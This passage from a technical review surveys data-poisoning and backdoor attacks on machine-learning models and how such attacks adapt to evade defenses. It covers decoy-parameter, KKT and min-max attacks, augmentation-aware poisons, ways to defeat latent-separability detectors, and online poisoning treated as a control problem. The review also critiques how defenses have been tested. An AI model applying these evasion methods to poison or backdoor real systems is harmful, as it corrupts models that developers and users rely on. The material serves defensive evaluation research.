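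Good decoy parameters must produce many errors on test data but fit the clean training data fairly well, because a small amount of poison can't hold the model at parameters that fit the clean data badly. The program finds candidates by adding copies of mislabeled test examples to the clean data and training on the mixture. Koh and colleagues varied the examples and the number of copies, and got 99 candidates for the Enron dataset. They dropped any that had both a lower test error and a higher training loss than another candidate, which left 48. The trained model didn't have to reach the decoy exactly, and aiming for an unattainable decoy sometimes did more damage than reaching a modest one.

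Decoys also help the attacker get past the loss filter, which depends on the trained model. A successful attack changes that model a great deal, so the attacker can't use the old filter as a guide. Requiring poisons to have a low loss under the current model would also prevent them from changing it. But if the attack works, the final model will be close to the decoy, so the attacker can require a low loss under the decoy instead.

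Hu and colleagues' later attack on world models also starts by choosing the trained model.

#### The min-max attack

The third attack builds on earlier work by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang. It replaces the loss on test data with the loss on the training data, including the poison. The attacker then tries to raise the same loss that the defender tries to lower, so the two nested problems become a single minimax problem that gradient descent can solve. At each step, the program looks among the points the defense would accept for the one the current model fits worst, adds it to the poison, and updates the model.

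The earlier version of the attack is weak against the loss filter because it picks points that the model fits badly. On Enron, the filter held the error to 10%. Koh and colleagues then required each point to have a low loss under decoy parameters, which raised the error to 23.7%.

The min-max attack can also choose the label of each poison as it runs, which makes it practical for more than two classes. A ten-class support vector machine may need up to 90 distinct poisons, and trying every way of dividing the budget among them would take too long. On all ten MNIST digits, the attack raised the error from 7.5% to at least 13.7% against the filters shown. The attack works only for indiscriminate poisoning, because training loss is a poor approximation of the loss on a few chosen targets.

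#### Results and running times

The table gives error rates with 3% poison and filters that the attacker fitted once, on clean data. Without poison, the error was 2.9% on Enron and 11.9% on IMDB.

| Attack | Enron error | Time to reach 17% error on Enron | IMDB error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 286 minutes | Too slow to run |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27 seconds | 27.8% |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 28 minutes | 29.2% |

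The KKT attack was more than 600 times as fast as the influence attack and did more damage, even though it ran on two processor cores while the influence attack also had a GPU. So accounting for the defense didn't require much computation. Most of the speedup came from choosing in advance the model that training should produce.

None of the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters. Flipping the labels of real examples was fast but did much less damage, because the attacker could not control where the poisons were.

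The L2 filter was essential, because without it a poison could be arbitrarily far from the rest of the data. The slab filter reduced the error by a few percentage points on every dataset. The loss filter did the same on Enron, mainly because rounding sometimes gave a poison a high loss. The k-NN and SVD filters contributed almost nothing, though a defender who tested them only on scattered poisons might have thought they worked well.

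Koh and colleagues suspect that Enron and IMDB were easier to attack because they have more features and their classes are harder to separate. The weak result on MNIST-1-7 was at least partly due to the defense, since earlier work had proved that the L2 and slab filters together limit the damage any small amount of poison can do there.

#### What happens when the attacker is wrong about the victim

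The three attacks assume the attacker knows how the victim trains. Koh and colleagues tested this assumption on Enron by changing, without telling the attacker, the victim's regularization, which keeps the parameters small. With a tenth of the expected regularization and the L2 filter in place, the error was below 10% under the influence attack but still reached 22% under the min-max attack.

With the L2 filter in place, more regularization generally increased the victim's error, even though it limits the effect of any single example. A heavily regularized model has trouble fitting both the poisons and the clean examples, so it fits the clean ones less well. More regularization did sometimes help the loss filter catch more poisons.

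The victim's training method mattered most for the loss filter. Of the five filters, only this one greatly reduced the damage from all three attacks when the victim trained with a single pass of stochastic gradient descent, or used the logistic loss instead of the one the attacker expected. A poison's loss, unlike its position, depends on the model the victim trains, so an attacker who guesses wrong may leave the poisons exposed. Koh and colleagues advise attackers to keep the poisons' loss well below the expected threshold.

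Their results are for linear models, whose training has a single best solution that the attacker can compute. They leave neural networks as an open question. The poisons evade only automatic filters, and a person might notice that no real sentence would produce the word counts that make up an Enron poison.

### Adapting to random changes in the training images

An attacker can adapt to some defenses with almost no extra effort. To improve accuracy, many developers randomly shift, crop and flip training images so that a network learns to recognize objects in different positions. These changes also disturb the fine pixel patterns that clean-label poisons depend on.

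Geiping and colleagues measured how random changes to the training images affect gradient matching, a poisoning attack. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, using a single surrogate model to craft the poisons. The attack succeeded every time when the victim trained on the images unchanged, and 32.5% of the time when the victim randomly shifted, cropped and flipped them. When the researchers made the same kinds of random changes while crafting the poisons, success against that defense rose to 91.25%.

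The attacker can do this because each random change is a calculation that a computer can differentiate. If an image moves half a pixel to the left, each new pixel is a mixture of two old ones, and the program can calculate how to alter the original pixels to get the intended effect after the move. Using a different random change at every step favors patterns that work after most of the changes over patterns that work only in one exact position.

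Geiping and colleagues found that the random changes could replace an ensemble of eight surrogate models without adding computing time. The percentages come from only ten combinations of target and poison class, and the standard error of the 32.5% figure is about 12 percentage points. Even so, the differences are too large to be mostly chance.

Ordinary augmentation stops about two-thirds of these attacks when the attacker hasn't allowed for it, but fewer than one in ten when the attacker has. A developer who tests only the first case would therefore overestimate the protection. To allow for augmentation, the attacker needs to know only the kinds of change the victim is likely to use, not the exact settings.

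### Hiding a backdoor inside the network

Many backdoor detectors examine a network's internal representations instead of the training examples. The defender trains a model on the suspicious data, takes all the images labeled "parrot", and looks at how the model represents them. Real parrots tend to form one cluster and dogs with a yellow sticker and the label "parrot" another, because the model classifies the dogs by the sticker. The defender then removes the smaller or stranger cluster.

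Some backdoor detectors assume that poisoned and clean examples have separable representations inside the network, a property called latent separability. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* that this held for a wide range of existing backdoor attacks. The assumption was reasonable for attacks that were not designed to violate it.

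They then designed attacks to evade the defense. One component is a set of images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, such as a dog with a sticker and the label "dog". The model can no longer rely on the sticker alone to classify an image as a parrot, so it has to combine the sticker with other features, which brings the poisoned images closer to the clean ones. The correctly labeled images also make Neural Cleanse less effective.

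These extra images weaken the link between trigger and label, which could stop the backdoor from working. The second component compensates by using varied, less conspicuous forms of the trigger in the poisoned training images and a stronger form when attacking the finished model. Varying the trigger also spreads out the poisoned images in the network's internal representations, so they are less likely to form a cluster of their own.

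The 2023 version of *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi et al.) reports attacks that got past existing detectors that rely on separation. The attacker needs to alter only a small amount of training data and has no control over training. The paper also reports that attack success stayed high, with a negligible loss of accuracy on clean images.

The method needs no bilevel optimization, because the attacker follows fixed rules for choosing labels and placing triggers. It does need more poisoned data, because some of the images make the backdoor harder to detect but don't train the model to respond to the trigger.

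Defenders have since looked for other ways to separate poisoned examples from clean ones. *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense* (2025) acknowledges that strong attacks can break the separation between representations, so it uses the influence of training examples to detect poison instead. An attacker then has to defeat a different assumption. A detector has to assume some particular difference between backdoors and natural features, because a trigger predicts a label just as a beak predicts "bird".

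### Looking ordinary without knowing the defense

An attacker may not know which defense the victim uses. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (January 2026) studies this case in regression models, which predict a number such as a house price. The attacker knows the training data and the model but crafts poisons as if the victim had no defense, adding a penalty for any poison that would look unusual.

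The penalty uses the regression line fitted to clean data and the typical size of its errors, $\sigma$. For a single poison at a height $u$ above or below the line, it is proportional to

$$(u-\sigma)^2(u+\sigma)^2=(u^2-\sigma^2)^2.$$

The penalty is zero when the poison is exactly one typical error from the line. If a model's predictions are usually off by about $20,000, a poison priced $20,000 above the line has no penalty. At $40,000 above the line, the penalty is nine times that of a poison on the line, and at $60,000 it is 64 times. The penalty thus keeps poisons within the normal scatter of the data and stops them from settling on the line, where they would do no harm.

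Balancing damage against suspicion takes extra computation because the two are measured on different scales. Without a correction, the poisons jump suddenly from extreme outliers to ordinary points as $\alpha$ changes. To find the right scale for the penalty, the algorithm first crafts a full set of poisons optimized only for damage. It then crafts the set that the attacker will use.

A stealthy attack also needs a large share of poisoned data. If a share $e$ of the data lies one typical error $\sigma$ above the line, spread evenly along it, the line rises by about $e\sigma$. That is $0.03\sigma$ with 3% poison, which hardly matters, but $0.45\sigma$ with 45%, the highest share in the experiments. The paper argues that large shares are realistic when data comes from sensors, because devices from the same supplier often have the same vulnerability, so an attacker who can compromise one can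 compromise many.

The experiments covered three existing defenses and four datasets (loans, heart disease, house prices and household energy use). TRIM repeatedly refits the model to the examples with the smallest errors. SEVER removes examples whose gradients stand out, and Huber regression gives less weight to large errors. The stealthiest attacks did less damage to an unprotected model than the unrestrained ones, but in most cases the defenses increased the damage from the stealthiest attacks. Small neural networks gave similar results on the two datasets used to test them.

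The TRIM defense can make things worse because it assumes that poisons have larger errors than clean examples. When there are many poisons, the fitted line moves toward them, and some clean examples end up farther from it than the poisons. TRIM then throws out those clean examples and keeps the poisons. In a synthetic example, it began to miss poisons when they made up about 24% of the training data, even though the researchers had given it the number of poisons.

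Some of the harm probably comes from how the researchers configured the defenses. They set TRIM and SEVER to reject 40% of the training examples in every test, to prepare for up to 45% poison. When the poison share was low, most of the rejected examples must have been clean. A defender expecting less poison would reject fewer examples and might lose less accuracy, so the results don't show that these defenses are always worse than no defense.

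### What the attacker gains from knowing the defense

None of these experiments compares an attack that accounts for a defense with one that doesn't on the same victim. The regression paper acknowledges that its attack may be weaker than one designed with full knowledge of the defense. Koh and colleagues raised the error on Enron about eightfold with 3% poisoned data, whereas the regression attack relied on much larger shares to do serious damage while looking ordinary. The tasks and error measures differ too much to show how much of that gap comes from knowledge of the defense.

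Knowing the defense can also save computation. An attacker who knows the boundary can put poisons right at its edge in a single crafting run. Without that knowledge, the attacker must choose how cautious to be and may have to craft several sets with different values of $\alpha$. An attacker who can't observe the result can't tell which set was best, and unnecessary caution weakens the attack.

An attacker's precise knowledge of a defense can become outdated when the victim changes its setup. Poisons placed just inside a filter's threshold fail if the defender tightens it slightly, and the loss filter caught far more poisons when Koh and colleagues changed the victim's training method. Some attacks can evade several defenses. The regression attack could evade TRIM and SEVER without targeting either, because both rely on poisons having unusually large errors or gradients. Koh and colleagues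 designed their poisons to pass all five filters, so they didn't need to know which one the victim would use.

Hiding which defense is in use gives little protection if that defense makes the same assumption as many published ones. The defender may gain more by withholding the training details an attacker needs to predict a poison's loss. This stops helping if the attacker learns those details or leaves enough margin to tolerate a wrong guess.

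## What happened when defenses were tested against adaptive attacks

*SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defenses, covers 183 defenses from leading AI and security venues and finds that they are "almost never tested against adaptive attackers", meaning attackers who know how the defense works. The reviewers then tested 15 representative defenses. Selected defenses performed substantially worse on harder datasets and against adaptive, stealthy attacks than in their published results.

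Most existing adaptive tests come from the people who built the defense. They know its weak points best but also have a reason to want the attack to fail, so the details of each test matter.

### Training on homemade poisons

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, adapted adversarial training, a defense against evasion. Originally, the defender alters training images to fool the model and trains it to classify them correctly anyway. Geiping and colleagues did the same with poisons.

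For each batch of training images, the defense randomly selects about three quarters to use as simulated poisons and uses the rest as targets. It picks a wrong label for the targets and runs five steps of gradient matching, which alter the simulated poisons so that training on them would make the model more likely to give the targets that label. It then trains the model on both groups with their correct labels. The defender doesn't need verified clean data or to know which images an attacker has altered.

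The attacker in these tests knew the architecture, the training settings and the defense, but not the victim model's random starting parameters or the order of the training images. The attacker adapted by training a surrogate model with the same defense and using it to craft the poisons, because a surrogate trained without the defense would have given misleading gradients.

On CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training data poisoned, gradient matching succeeded in 18 of 20 trials against an ordinary ResNet-18 and in none against a defended one. The defense lowered accuracy on clean images from 92.0% to 88.3% and increased training time from 16 minutes to more than four hours. The defender trained only against gradient matching, but the defense also worked against other attacks. When victims fine-tuned every layer, it cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 80% to 8%.

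These results are strong but leave some room for doubt. An attack with a true success rate of 14% would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. The test of MetaPoison, whose success rate fell from 70% to 10%, was not adaptive, because it used downloaded poisons made for ordinary networks. In a small test under conditions that favored it, Convex Polytope still succeeded 40% of the time, down from 90%.

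The attacker also made little effort to find good poisons. Training the defended surrogate took about four hours, but crafting the poisons took only about five minutes and used one random starting point instead of the original eight. An attacker with more computing power could craft poisons on several defended surrogates at once.

Geiping and colleagues also tested a backdoor attack that pasted a tiny patch onto 5% of the training images. The defender practiced by pasting patches of random noise onto images during training. This cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 30% when the patch was random noise, but only from 80% to 66% when it was a small Firefox logo. An attacker who knows that the defender practices with noise can therefore switch to a logo with no extra effort. Practicing with patches cut from other training images lowered both success rates to about 26%.

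### Gradient masking

Geiping and colleagues tried a second adaptation, in which the attacker ran the defense's algorithm on the poisons while crafting them. This weakened the attack, which they attribute to gradient masking.

Gradient masking happens when a defense makes the attacker's gradient useless but doesn't stop the poisons that would work. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to the nearest ten. Raising a pixel from 52 to 53 then changes nothing, so the gradient is zero and the attacker's program makes no progress. But raising it from 52 to 58 changes the rounded value from 50 to 60, which might be enough for the attack. An attacker could discover this by trying larger changes, or by calculating the gradient as if there were no rounding.

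Random alterations can cause a similar problem. They leave a nonzero gradient, but it varies so much between calculations that the steps largely cancel out.

We therefore learn little about the defense from the failure of this second adaptation. An attacker who knows about a defense can still use the old poisons, so the best adaptive attack can't be worse than the best non-adaptive one. If an adaptive attack does worse, the search for good poisons has failed. Geiping and colleagues were right to report results for the stronger attack, which used the retrained surrogate. But a better search might have found poisons that work, for instance by averaging the gradient over many random alterations or by not using gradients at all.

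Some evidence suggests that the defense does more than hide the gradient. In one test, the defender trained a network on poisons it had made itself, and the victim then retrained the last layer with no defense. The Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 100% against an ordinary network. Most of the protection must therefore have come from the representation the network had already learned. Plots of that representation suggest that when poisons moved close to the target, the defended network classified them as the target's class, as if they were mislabeled images, instead of moving the target into the poisons' class.

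Including a defense when crafting poisons can also help the attacker. Geiping and colleagues found that poisons crafted this way could overcome ordinary adversarial training, as long as the defender's alterations were smaller than the attacker's. A tester therefore has to try poisons crafted both with and without the defense.

### Friendly Noise and the 2^p argument

Slightly changing the pixels of a clean-label poison can spoil its carefully matched gradient. In *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022) used this weakness to build a defense that adds two kinds of noise to every training image.

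The first kind is fixed. After five epochs of training, the defender looks for the largest change to each image $x$ that barely affects the model's output $f(x)$:

$$\epsilon=\arg\min_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty\le 16}\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x+\epsilon)\,\|\,f(x)\big)-\lambda\|\epsilon\|_2.$$

The first term measures how much the noise $\epsilon$ changes the predicted probabilities, the second rewards larger noise, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. No pixel may change by more than 16 brightness levels. The second kind of noise is random and changes every epoch. In one version, each pixel goes up or down by 16 levels with equal probability.

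In tests with 20 poisoned datasets, the defense cut the success rate of gradient matching from 75% to 0% and lowered accuracy by only two percentage points. Training took 37 minutes, compared with four and a half hours for the defense that trains on poisons the defender makes. But when the victim retrained only the last layer, Bullseye Polytope still succeeded 35% of the time, even though it wasn't adapted to the defense, and accuracy fell from 92% to 79%.

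Liu and colleagues accept that an attacker could reproduce the fixed noise, but argue that the random noise makes adaptive attacks computationally impractical. The random noise shifts each pixel up or down, so the attacker would have to prepare for all $2^p$ possible patterns in an image with $p$ pixels, or about $10^{308}$ for a CIFAR-10 image with 1,024 pixels.

But the attacker doesn't have to go through them all. Research on evasion has shown that an attacker can deal with a randomized defense by averaging over a sample. If $\mathcal{B}$ is the attacker's loss, $\Delta$ the change to the poisons and $\mu$ the random noise, then

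$$\nabla_\Delta\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\mathcal{B}(\Delta+\mu)\big]\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_\Delta\,\mathcal{B}(\Delta+\mu_j).$$

The left side is the gradient of the average loss over every possible noise pattern, and the right side estimates it from $k$ random ones. The error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$, so 100 samples give a tenth of the error of one sample, however many patterns exist. Similarly, an opinion poll's accuracy depends on how many people the pollster asks and hardly at all on the size of the country. Gradient matching already handles random shifts and crops by sampling them in this way.

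Random noise could still be a good defense if no small change to the pixels works under most noise patterns, because averaging over the patterns would then find only a poor compromise. An experiment might show whether such a change exists, but counting the patterns can't.

Liu and colleagues ran an adaptive attack using Sleeper Agent, a clean-label backdoor attack based on gradient matching, and added randomly sampled noise while crafting the poisons. In a second version, they also added fixed friendly noise from earlier runs.

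| Noise added during crafting | Success without the defense | Success against the defense |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 21.5% |
| Random | 80.3% | 31.1% |
| Random and friendly | 79.1% | 30.5% |

They conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot succeed", because the differences are within the margins of error of 8 to 9 percentage points. But the adapted attack worked on nearly a third of the test images, which might be enough for an attacker. The margins are also probably too wide. They match the formula $\sqrt{p(1-p)/24}$, where $p$ is now the success rate. This formula treats each of the 24 poisoned datasets as a single success or failure, but each dataset gave a percentage measured on 1,000 images. For percentages, the formula gives roughly the largest possible standard error, so the increase of about ten points may well be real.

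Liu and colleagues don't report how many noise patterns the attack sampled at each step, and they didn't try the same adaptation with gradient matching, whose success rate they had reduced to 0%. The adapted attack didn't break the defense, but this one test is too weak to show that averaging fails.

### Decoy shortcuts

A backdoor trigger is usually easier for a network to learn than the many features that distinguish a dog from a parrot. The defense in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, from August 2026, exploits this. The defender adds a small side branch that runs from the image straight to the final classifier, and trains it together with the main network. The branch tends to learn the trigger first. Extra terms in the loss then keep the main network from learning it too, and the defender deletes the branch after training.

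The paper tests this against three attacks by someone who has the clean data and knows the architecture. In each, the attacker trains a surrogate on the poisoned images while altering those images, by at most 8 brightness levels per pixel, to counter part of the defense:

- The first attack keeps the surrogate uncertain about the poisoned images so that it learns them slowly. Its success rate fell from 99.99% to 0% when the researchers applied the defense.
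- The second stops the side branch from learning the poisoned images. Its success rate fell from 99.84% to 0.01%.
- The third makes the poisoned images look like clean ones in the network's internal representation. Its success rate fell from 80.84% to 1.90%.

This comparison is flawed because the high success rates appear to come from the surrogate models that the attacker trained while optimizing the poisons, and the low ones from new networks with different random starting parameters. The paper attributes the drops to the optimized triggers transferring poorly to a retrained model. If that is right, the same poisons might have failed on a new network even without a defense, but the paper does not report that test.

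MetaPoison avoids this problem by using 24 surrogate models. Here the attacker optimized for ten epochs, taking three small steps per image, against a defender who trained for 200 epochs.

Other results in the paper suggest a starting point for a stronger attack. WaNet, an existing backdoor attack that slightly warps images, was not designed to beat this defense. It succeeded only 1.3% of the time when the side branch had the standard two blocks of layers, but about 80% of the time when the branch had one block or three. An attacker can't change the size of the branch, but could try making the trigger simpler or more complicated until two blocks is the wrong size for it.

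### Text summarization

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, from June 2026, describes two defenses for models that summarize text. One filters the training data by estimating how strongly each example influences the model, then checking the top 20% for problems such as a negative summary of a positive document. The other audits a finished model by making small changes to the opening sentences of some documents and measuring how much more often the summaries then leave those sentences out. Clean models score 3.0 on average, and the audit flags any model above 7.5 as poisoned.

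The researchers tested three redesigned attacks, with poisons making up 10% of the data. The most successful one spread the poisons evenly across high, medium and low levels of influence. The filter then missed about 26% of the poisons, up from 10%, but the audit still flagged the models, with an average score of 8.1, down from 8.5. Combining several kinds of harm in one dataset had a smaller effect on the filter and raised the audit score to 9.3.

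The third redesign moved the small changes from the beginning of the test documents to the middle and end. This seems to be more a check on the audit than an attack on it, since the auditor chooses where they go.

None of the redesigned attacks optimized the poisons to lower the audit score, even though 8.1 is only just above the threshold. The paper also doesn't report how much harm the low-influence poisons did. If they barely changed the summaries, a filter that misses them has lost very little. (The numbers are inconsistent too. The introduction mentions four adaptive attacks and says the defense removed 78–82% of the poisoned behavior, but the results section covers three attacks and gives 89–91%.)

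### What evasion costs the attacker

Singh, Roy and So (2025), in *Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems*, measured how much harm an attack can still do after evading a defense. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a server, which combines them. An attacker who controls some of the devices can send harmful updates.

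The server in this system checks each update with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input feature contributes to a model's predictions. It rejects updates that change these contributions in an unusual way. Singh and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of this check, and the attacker searched for the most harmful update that kept the contributions close to those of the previous round. The attack lowered accuracy by 12.3%, compared with 32.1% when the attacker ignored the check.

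Evading the check reduced the attack's damage by more than half, from 32.1% to 12.3%. But the defense failed to stop the remaining 12.3%, which is more than the damage from an ordinary attack. When 30% of the devices flipped labels, the system's accuracy fell by less than five percentage points. This comparison is rough because Singh and colleagues do not state the dataset, the share of compromised devices or how they calculated the 12.3% and 32.1% figures. They also found that an attacker could evade the check by making very small changes over 50 rounds, which lowered accuracy by 7.3%.

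Evading a defense does not always weaken an attack this much. Adding random noise during crafting lowered Sleeper Agent's success rate against undefended models by only about three percentage points. Koh and colleagues' poisons passed five filters and still did severe damage.

The difference probably depends on what the defense measures. A large change in feature importance is closely tied to the harm an update does, so an attacker can't easily hide the change without reducing the harm. But the distance from a poison to its nearest neighbors has little to do with harm, so an attacker can shrink it without weakening the attack.

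### What a fair test reports

A fair test states what the attacker knows, including whether they know the training settings and any random choices. In a good example, Geiping and colleagues let the attacker copy the whole defense but not the victim's random starting parameters, which an outsider could hardly know.

It also reports how much computation the attacker and defender each used. The defenders in these tests often trained for hours, while the attackers spent minutes crafting the poison or took only a few steps per image. A tester can give the attacker more surrogates, restarts and steps until the success rate stops rising. If the rate is still rising when the test ends, the result shows only what an attacker with that much computation can do.

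Testing a defense against one attack design is not enough, because the attack may fail for reasons unrelated to the defense, such as a masked gradient. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) designs separate attacks against the two models its defense relies on, one trained on the suspicious data and the other a public model called CLIP. *TED-LaST* (2025) strengthens existing adaptive attacks, shows that they defeat other detectors, and then tests its own detector against them. It reports precision above 90% and an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of malicious samples found, above 85%. A detector that barely reached both figures would still miss about one malicious sample in five.

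Some targets are much easier to poison than others, so testers should also try enough easy and hard targets and report the results for each group separately. To show with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than 5% of the time, they need about 59 trials with no successes.

Finally, the tester should train a new model on the same adapted poisons with the defense off. Otherwise, an attack that never worked on a new model looks the same as one that the defense stopped. Liu and colleagues ran this control, and their adapted attack still succeeded about 80% of the time, so the defense accounts for most of the fall to 31%.

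## Attacks that change during training or between training runs

The attackers in those tests finished their poisons before the victim started training. An attacker who relies on feedback has to wait for each result before revising the poison. The wait may be seconds for a model that learns continuously, or months for a large language model if the attacker needs the next release.

### What the attacker has to observe

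To improve on a failed attempt, an attacker needs some information about what happened to it. More detailed information allows better corrections but usually requires more access.

| Observation | How the attacker could get it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming training data | Intercept the data stream, or collect similar data | Access to the victim's systems, or a less accurate picture |
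| Current parameters | Join a shared training project, or train a copy on the same data | Participation, or computation and the data |
| The model's answers | Query the product | Fees, and a wait for each update |
| The filter's decisions | Infer them from changes in the model | Many queries, because few victims announce what they rejected |

Most theoretical work assumes the attacker has everything in this table. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, defend this assumption for a detector that learns from a web server's traffic, arguing that anyone who can listen to the same traffic can train a nearly identical detector. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, study models that learn from user feedback. They let the attacker see the whole course of training because they want to limit the worst possible damage.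 They add that a well-informed attacker may be able to work out hidden parameters from a model's answers alone. This is much harder with a large language model than with the small models in these papers.

### Poisoning as a control problem

In online learning, the victim updates the model after each new example or small batch. An attacker who sees the current model before choosing the next poisoned example can correct earlier mistakes, so they don't have to predict the whole training run. But each poisoned example affects every later version of the model, so the one that does the most harm now may not be the best choice.

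Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe this as a Markov decision process, a standard way to model a series of choices with uncertain results. It has these parts:

- The state is $s_t=(\theta_t,z_t)$, the model's current parameters and the next clean example.
- The action is $a_t$, the example that the attacker gives the victim in place of $z_t$.
- The victim's update rule $f$ then produces new parameters, $\theta_{t+1}=f(\theta_t,a_t)$, and another clean example arrives at random.
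- The reward is $r_t=-\big[\lambda\,g_{\text{nef}}(\theta_t)+g_{\text{per}}(z_t,a_t)\big]$.

The term $g_{\text{nef}}$ is small when the model is close to what the attacker wants, $g_{\text{per}}$ measures how much the attacker changed the example, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. (Zhang and colleagues minimize a cost, which is this reward with the sign reversed.) The attacker looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing an action in any state, that maximizes the expected value of

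$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t.$$

The discount $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

This attacker can alter every example. Bose and colleagues use a more limited attacker, where each example has a fixed probability of coming from the attacker and is otherwise clean. This setup is closer to a product with many users, a few of them malicious. The attacker maximizes the average harm over time.

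The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' paper knows the update rule, the starting parameters and all the data so far, but not future data. The update rule has no randomness, so the attacker can calculate the current parameters without reading them from the victim's computer. This works only while the attacker sees everything the model learns from, because any missed examples make their copy of the parameters less accurate.

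### How far ahead the attacker has to plan

Zhang and colleagues tested two ways to find a policy. The first makes a new plan each time an example arrives. It simulates future data by sampling from past data, finds the best sequence of poisons for the next 20 or 80 steps, and uses only the first poison in that sequence. The second uses reinforcement learning to find a policy from 1,000 examples collected before the attack, then applies that policy without further planning.

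In a small clustering problem, the total cost was 3,643 without an attack, 1,265 with repeated planning and 1,267 with reinforcement learning. An attacker who knew all the future data reached 1,256. The planning and reinforcement learning attacks both made large changes to the data early on, which raised their costs at first, but needed only small changes once the model was near the target.

The reinforcement learning attack took 24 hours on a 12-core processor. Zhang and colleagues gave the planning attack up to 24 hours for 300 steps, or nearly five minutes per step, even though the data had no more than 30 features. An attack that takes that long per step can't keep up if examples arrive more often. On three datasets, the time limit let the planning attack look only 20 steps ahead, and it did worse than reinforcement learning.

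A greedy attack, which considers only the immediate cost, needs far less computation. On all ten real datasets, it was barely better than no attack. However, *Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) found that greedy attacks can do almost as well as an attacker who knows the future.

The difference is mostly in what "greedy" means. A poison has no effect until the model has trained on it, so an attacker who considers only the immediate effect has little reason to change anything. Margiotta and colleagues' attacker looks one step ahead and multiplies the harm at that step by a large weight, which represents how long the poison will keep affecting the model. In their linear example, the weight is about 50. The attacker finds a suitable weight by simulating training on past data, which can take a long time for a complex model.

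Their attacker also makes a simpler choice, because they change only labels. For each batch, they pick one number $a$ and replace the correct label $y$ with

$$(1-a)\,y+a\,y^*,$$

where $y^*$ is the label they want the model to learn. All the experiments ran on a single graphics card. Reinforcement learning was impractical for large networks, because its policy would have to take all the network's parameters as input.

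#### A sudden collapse in accuracy

Margiotta and colleagues also worked out where a linear model ends up. Let $C$ be the price the attacker puts on changing labels. With very large batches, the best attack moves the model a fraction

$$d=\frac{1}{1+C}$$

of the way from the correct parameters $w$ to the attacker's target. If the attacker wants every answer reversed, the target is $-w$, and the model settles at $(1-2d)\,w$. For any $d$ below one half, this is a shrunken version of $w$ that gives the same yes-or-no answers, so accuracy stays at 100%. Once $d$ passes one half the sign changes, and accuracy drops to zero.

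A defender who monitors only accuracy would therefore get no warning from this model. With smaller batches, the drop is more gradual. Margiotta and colleagues saw similar collapses on handwritten digits and photographs of cats and dogs, with models ranging from logistic regression to a ResNet-18 in which only the last layer was trained.

Small batches help the attacker. At $C=1$, the greedy attack moves the model 75% of the way when examples arrive one at a time and 55% when they arrive in batches of ten. With one example, the attacker can tailor the change to it, but with ten, the attacker has to compromise on a single number for all of them. An attacker who can choose a separate number for each label moves the model 75% of the way at any batch size.

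These attackers alter every batch, and most of the results assume they alter every label in it. If they alter only a share $\rho$ of the labels in a large batch, and don't make larger changes to compensate, the fraction becomes $1/(1+C/\rho)$. At $C=1$, the fraction is 50% if they alter every label, 9% if they alter 10% of the labels, and 3% if they alter 3%. Margiotta and colleagues did not test any defenses.

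### Which filters slow the poison down

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018) introduced two kinds of attacker. A semi-online attacker knows the whole data stream in advance and cares only about the final model. A fully online attacker knows only the data that has already arrived and wants the model to make errors throughout training. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) studied four defenses against both kinds of attacker, using logistic regression trained with one gradient step per example.

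In logistic regression, each training step moves the parameters directly along the example's feature vector, or directly against it, depending on the label. A semi-online attacker with target parameters $\theta^*$ can therefore add poisons that point from the current parameters toward $\theta^*$. If the filter accepts even short vectors in that direction, the number of poisons needed is at most about

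$$K=C\log(\lambda/\epsilon),$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the target parameters, $\epsilon$ is how close the attacker wants to get, and $C$ is now a constant that depends on the filter and the learning rate. Getting ten times closer always takes the same number of extra poisons. But if all the examples the filter accepts lie in a convex region with no point in that direction, the attacker can never reach the target.

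| Defense | What it accepts | Effect on a semi-online attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Length limit | Examples whose feature vectors are not too long | Always allows rapid poisoning |
| Outside labeling | The attacker's inputs, with labels from an annotator | Depends on whether correctly labeled inputs point toward the target |
| Distance to class average | Examples near the average of their class | Allows rapid poisoning if the threshold is loose, and can block the target if it is tight |
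| Slab | Examples near their class average, measured along the line joining the two averages | Has the same two outcomes, but blocked attacks at looser thresholds in the tests |

For the last two defenses, "loose" means that the accepted region includes the origin, where every feature is zero. A region around the origin contains short vectors in every direction, so the attacker can always take small steps toward the target.

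Wang and colleagues set their filters using clean data that the attacker could not change. The slab filter could stop the attacker from reversing the classifier even when it was loose enough to accept 70–80% of the clean examples. Koh and colleagues had found the slab filter much less useful, but their filters removed only 5% of the data. The concentrated attack that beat Koh and colleagues' filters did poorly in Wang and colleagues' experiments, because it does not account for the order in which an online model sees its examples.

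#### When clean data undo the damage

A fully online attacker also has to deal with the clean examples that arrive between poisons. Wang and colleagues constructed two extreme cases, both with one poison for every ten clean examples and only a length limit as a defense. In the first, the input is either 1 or −1, and its sign is the label. Any one clean example is enough to learn the whole rule, so the attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of the clean examples.

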